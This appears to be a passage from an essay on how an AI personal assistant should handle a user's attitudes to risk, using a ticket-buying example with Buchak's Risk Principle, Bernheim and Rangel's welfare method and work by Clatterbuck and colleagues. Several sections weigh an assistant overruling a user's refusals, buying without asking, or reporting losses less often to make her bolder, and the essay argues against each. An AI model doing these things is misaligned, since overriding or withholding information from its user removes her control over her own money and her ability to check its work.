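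The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a method for judging what is better for a person without assuming that he has a hidden preference, and Thoma defends it against Sugden. The method discards only choices that are clearly mistakes, such as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over mince pie because he wrongly thinks it contains meat. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better for him than another only if he never picks the other when both are available. If he picks chocolate or bananas depending on where the cafeteria puts them, the method ranks neither above the other.

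The traveler who refuses each cheap ticket but accepts twenty together is like the customer who switches between chocolate and bananas. If she refused single tickets because she overestimated the chance of losing money over the year, the assistant can disregard those refusals as mistakes. If she understood the odds and answered differently because the question changed, the method does not determine which answer reflects her real preference.

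Sugden's own criterion ranks sets of options instead of the options themselves, so an assistant can apply it without deciding which of a person's preferences is the true one. By this criterion, people are better off when they can choose everything they could before and something more. The assistant meets it by offering her the yearly plan alongside the separate tickets, but not by buying the cheap tickets without asking.

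Results alone also cannot show whether the assistant respected the person. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, imagines two moderately ill patients. One medicine fully cures one patient and leaves the other ill, with each equally likely to be cured. Another medicine partly cures both. Respecting the patients' wishes means giving the first medicine if both like risk and the second if both dislike it. The possible health outcomes are the same in either case, so a planner who looks only at health will give the same answer in both and go against the patients' unanimous wishes in at least one.

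Cibinel limits this argument to people who share the planner's evidence and whose preferences are rational. Some would allow a planner to override people who have false beliefs, but Cibinel leaves that question aside. Given the limit to shared evidence, an assistant has some excuse for doubting the traveler's refusals before she sees the odds for the whole year. It no longer has that excuse if she refuses the plan after she has seen and understood those odds.

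### When her attitude is unknown

Buchak has proposed a rule for choosing on someone else's behalf. Mogensen quotes the 2017 version, which Buchak calls the Risk Principle. It says that the chooser should use the person's own attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

The rule resembles good manners. Clatterbuck and colleagues repeat an example of Buchak's in which a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but he can stop to fix the belts without asking, even if that makes them late.

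Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. To someone that cautious, an even chance of an improvement is worth one sixth of the improvement. The table shows what some of the earlier offers are worth to her if she raises every probability to the power of about 2.58, which turns one half into one sixth.

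| Offer | Average gain | Value at Buchak's limit |
|---|---|---|
| One of Samuelson's tosses | $50 | −$50 |
| A hundred tosses | $5,000 | about +$3,900 |
| One non-refundable ticket | $20 | −$22 |
| Twenty non-refundable tickets | $400 | about +$102 |

Even at the limit, she refuses the single offers and accepts the bundles. Buchak's principle therefore sets how cautious an assistant should be with a stranger, but the right choice still depends on whether the assistant evaluates risks one at a time or together. It would buy twenty refundable tickets if it applied the principle trip by trip, but none if it applied the principle to the year as a whole.

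Clatterbuck and colleagues question the principle's preference for caution. An overcautious financial planner deprives a client of future income, which is the same kind of good as the savings a reckless planner might lose. Treating the lost savings as much worse than the missed income is already risk-averse. This is a fair criticism of the principle as a general rule, but it matters little when the assistant can ask the person. Caution is a sensible default if the assistant has to decide on an investment tonight, but it is a poor reason to keep buying overpriced tickets for a year, when there is time to ask.

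### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of an AI agent. A "proxy agent" represents its user and should take risks as she would. An "off-the-shelf tool" pursues good results with an attitude to risk that its developers chose. Users choose among tools with different track records, as they might choose an investment fund.

Three model portfolios from the brokerage Charles Schwab illustrate the choice of tools. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14 percent, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44 percent. An investor can choose among the portfolios without managing individual trades. Even the aggressive portfolio keeps a fifth of the money out of stocks, so these options also limit how much risk she can take.

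The two models reflect different views of why the person's caution matters. Suppose a financial adviser secretly puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a very risky bet and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The client has lost nothing she valued if her caution was only a strategy for getting money. But if she also valued not having such risks taken with her savings, the adviser has harmed her despite the profit.

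Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference is the most plausible rule for representatives, and they leave the rule for tools open. A personal assistant does both kinds of work. When it writes to its user's employer or family, people take it to speak for her, so it should be about as bold or cautious as she would be. But nobody judges her character by how it compares warranties, and there she may care only about the cost. She could reasonably want it to act as a representative for some tasks and a tool for others.

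### Three travelers

In this example, three travelers have each bought refundable tickets for every trip so far. The assistant shows two of them the plan to buy twenty cheap tickets, which saves $400 on average but has a 13 percent chance of a worse year. One accepts it and the other still refuses. Nobody has asked the third traveler. The table shows which ticket each approach would favor.

| Approach | Accepts the plan | Still refuses | Never asked |
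|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy for the user | Cheap | Refundable | Refundable until it asks |
| Buchak's principle | Cheap | Refundable | Cheap if it judges the year, refundable if it judges each trip |
| Bernheim and Rangel's method | Cheap if her earlier refusals were mistakes, otherwise no verdict | Refundable | Refundable, unless her choices were mistakes |
| Debiasing | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap |
| Risk-neutral tool | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap |

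(The debiasing row assumes that each dollar matters equally to her.)

The approaches give nearly the same result for the traveler who accepts. Buying her the cheap tickets sets aside her caution about single trips, but it follows a preference she stated when she had more information. Her answer covers this plan and others much like it, but it does not show what she thinks of a hundred-thousand-dollar investment or mean that she has stopped disliking losses.

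The real conflict arises when the traveler still refuses. An assistant that used debiasing or the risk-neutral tool would overrule her to save $400 a year. She may have a λ above 10, or she may mind each cancellation for reasons unrelated to the yearly total. The assistant can reasonably check that she understood the figures, because some people choose plainly worse options even when they see combined totals. After that, it should buy what she asks for. Clatterbuck and colleagues defend limits on users whose attitudes are unreasonable, but their clearest example is a driver who endangers other people, whereas the traveler is the only one who pays for her caution.

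Nobody has asked the third traveler what she wants. Her past purchases look the same as those the other two made before they saw the plan, so they can't show which of the two she resembles. Thoma observes in the paper on debiasing that asking people how they want to pursue their ends arguably removes the need for paternalism. Asking about a year of tickets takes a minute, and an assistant that could ask but guesses instead is hard to defend, even if it guesses right.

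Asking the person about every choice would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, though, and asking about each choice separately would bring back narrow bracketing. The assistant needs one answer that covers many choices.

### Consent to a standing risk policy

Kahneman and Lovallo recommended expecting to win a few and lose a few as a remedy for judging risks in isolation. Kahneman later advised adopting standing risk policies, such as never buying extended warranties. He said the risks should be independent, no single loss should be large enough to make the person worry about her overall finances, and the policy should not cover long shots. Even if a policy is wise by these conditions, an assistant needs its user's consent to that particular policy.

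The scope should be narrow enough for the traveler to picture what it covers. "Take good risks for me" could cover anything from a train ticket to a mortgage. She might instead approve non-refundable tickets that cost less than $300 and save at least $50, on trips she is at least 90 percent likely to take. She might exclude visits to a sick parent, where a cancelled trip would hurt for reasons other than money. The assistant would still ask her about any offer outside the scope.

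A loss limit protects her if the assistant has the odds wrong, but a limit that is too tight removes much of the policy's benefit. If the assistant goes back to refundable tickets after the first cancellation, her average saving falls from $400 to about $176 a year, and her chance of ending the year worse off rises from 13 to 41 percent. If it goes back only after the fifth cancellation, she can never lose more than $1,250 in a year. That limit takes effect in about 4 percent of years and reduces her average saving by less than $3 a year.

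She must also be able to revoke the policy. The problem is that she may then refuse each ticket as it comes up, as in Stefánsson's tragedy. Nobody should have to give up control of her travel to save $400, even though removing her right to withdraw would solve the problem. As a compromise, the assistant can let her refuse any single ticket without cancelling the policy, and show her the year's running total when she wants to cancel it altogether. The assistant may remind her once of what she decided in January, and should then do as she says.

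She also needs time to think before she consents. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after warning the human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before impact. They caution that developers may be tempted to seek last-second approvals to avoid legal liability. An assistant that asks her to confirm a risky booking moments before the price expires would likewise get her approval without giving her enough time to consider the risk.

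### Budgets that she keeps apart on purpose

Some narrow brackets help the person who uses them. Suppose a woman allows herself $150 a month for restaurants and puts $200 a month into a holiday fund. If she has spent her $150 by the 20th, an assistant that looks at all her money together might tell her that another $60 dinner is trivial. It would be right about that dinner, but the same advice every month would cost her $720 a year, which she set the separate budget to prevent.

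The assistant can consider a person's risks together without merging her budgets. It might combine travel and repair risks when deciding which insurance to decline, but still not move money from the holiday fund to the restaurant budget unless she tells it to. The savings from cheap tickets could likewise stay in the travel account.

If a broken boiler empties the repair budget while the holiday fund is full, keeping the two strictly separate could leave her without heating or push her into expensive debt. She could allow transfers for emergencies but not for treats. The assistant cannot tell from her accounts alone which boundaries she set to control her spending and which are left over from an old spreadsheet, so it should ask before combining budgets.

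### Reporting losses less often

A user who has agreed to judge her travel by the year may still hear about it one trip at a time. With a λ of 2.25, the twenty cheap tickets are worth about +345 to her as one yearly total, but −225 on average if she feels each result separately, even though her bank balance is the same. A cancellation will disappoint her whatever the assistant does, but the assistant need not report the lost $250 to her each time.

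Those messages may cause her needless distress and lead her to abandon a plan that she would approve of in December. But they also let her check the assistant's work. A company that profits from bold choices would benefit if she checked less often, which is a bad reason to send her fewer reports. The assistant can't know how much each report hurts her, and the field studies give mixed evidence on whether fewer reports would change her decisions. If it sends fewer, it should therefore do so because she wants fewer, not because it hopes to make her bolder.

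She can choose how often the assistant reports results when she approves the policy. The assistant could offer monthly, quarterly or yearly summaries, tell her that more frequent ones will show more losses, and let her see the full record whenever she likes. Reporting less often without her agreement would keep from her what was happening to her money.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after an especially bad outcome, the assistant could write to its user, state how likely the outcome was, and ask whether she still wants decisions of that kind. Their example is an outcome that had a 20 percent chance. In a hundred such decisions, the assistant would send about twenty of these messages, each inviting her to reconsider the policy because of a single loss. It would do better to write when the running total goes outside the range it forecast. If it forecast two cancellations in twenty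 trips and there were five, for example, it would have reason to ask whether its estimate was wrong.

Disclosure can be strict even when reporting periods are long. For funds without a fixed rate of return, American rules for workplace retirement plans require providers to show one-, five- and ten-year returns next to those of a market index for the same periods. An assistant could likewise compare what the year's tickets cost with what refundable ones would have cost, and list the cancellations under the total.

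The assistant should tell her promptly, without waiting for the summary, if she reaches her loss limit, if it finds an error in its own estimates, or if her circumstances change so that the risks are no longer independent or affordable. It should do the same whenever a delay would take away a choice she still has. For example, if the plan went badly wrong in March and she learned of it only in December, she would have gone nine months without knowing she had reason to revoke it.
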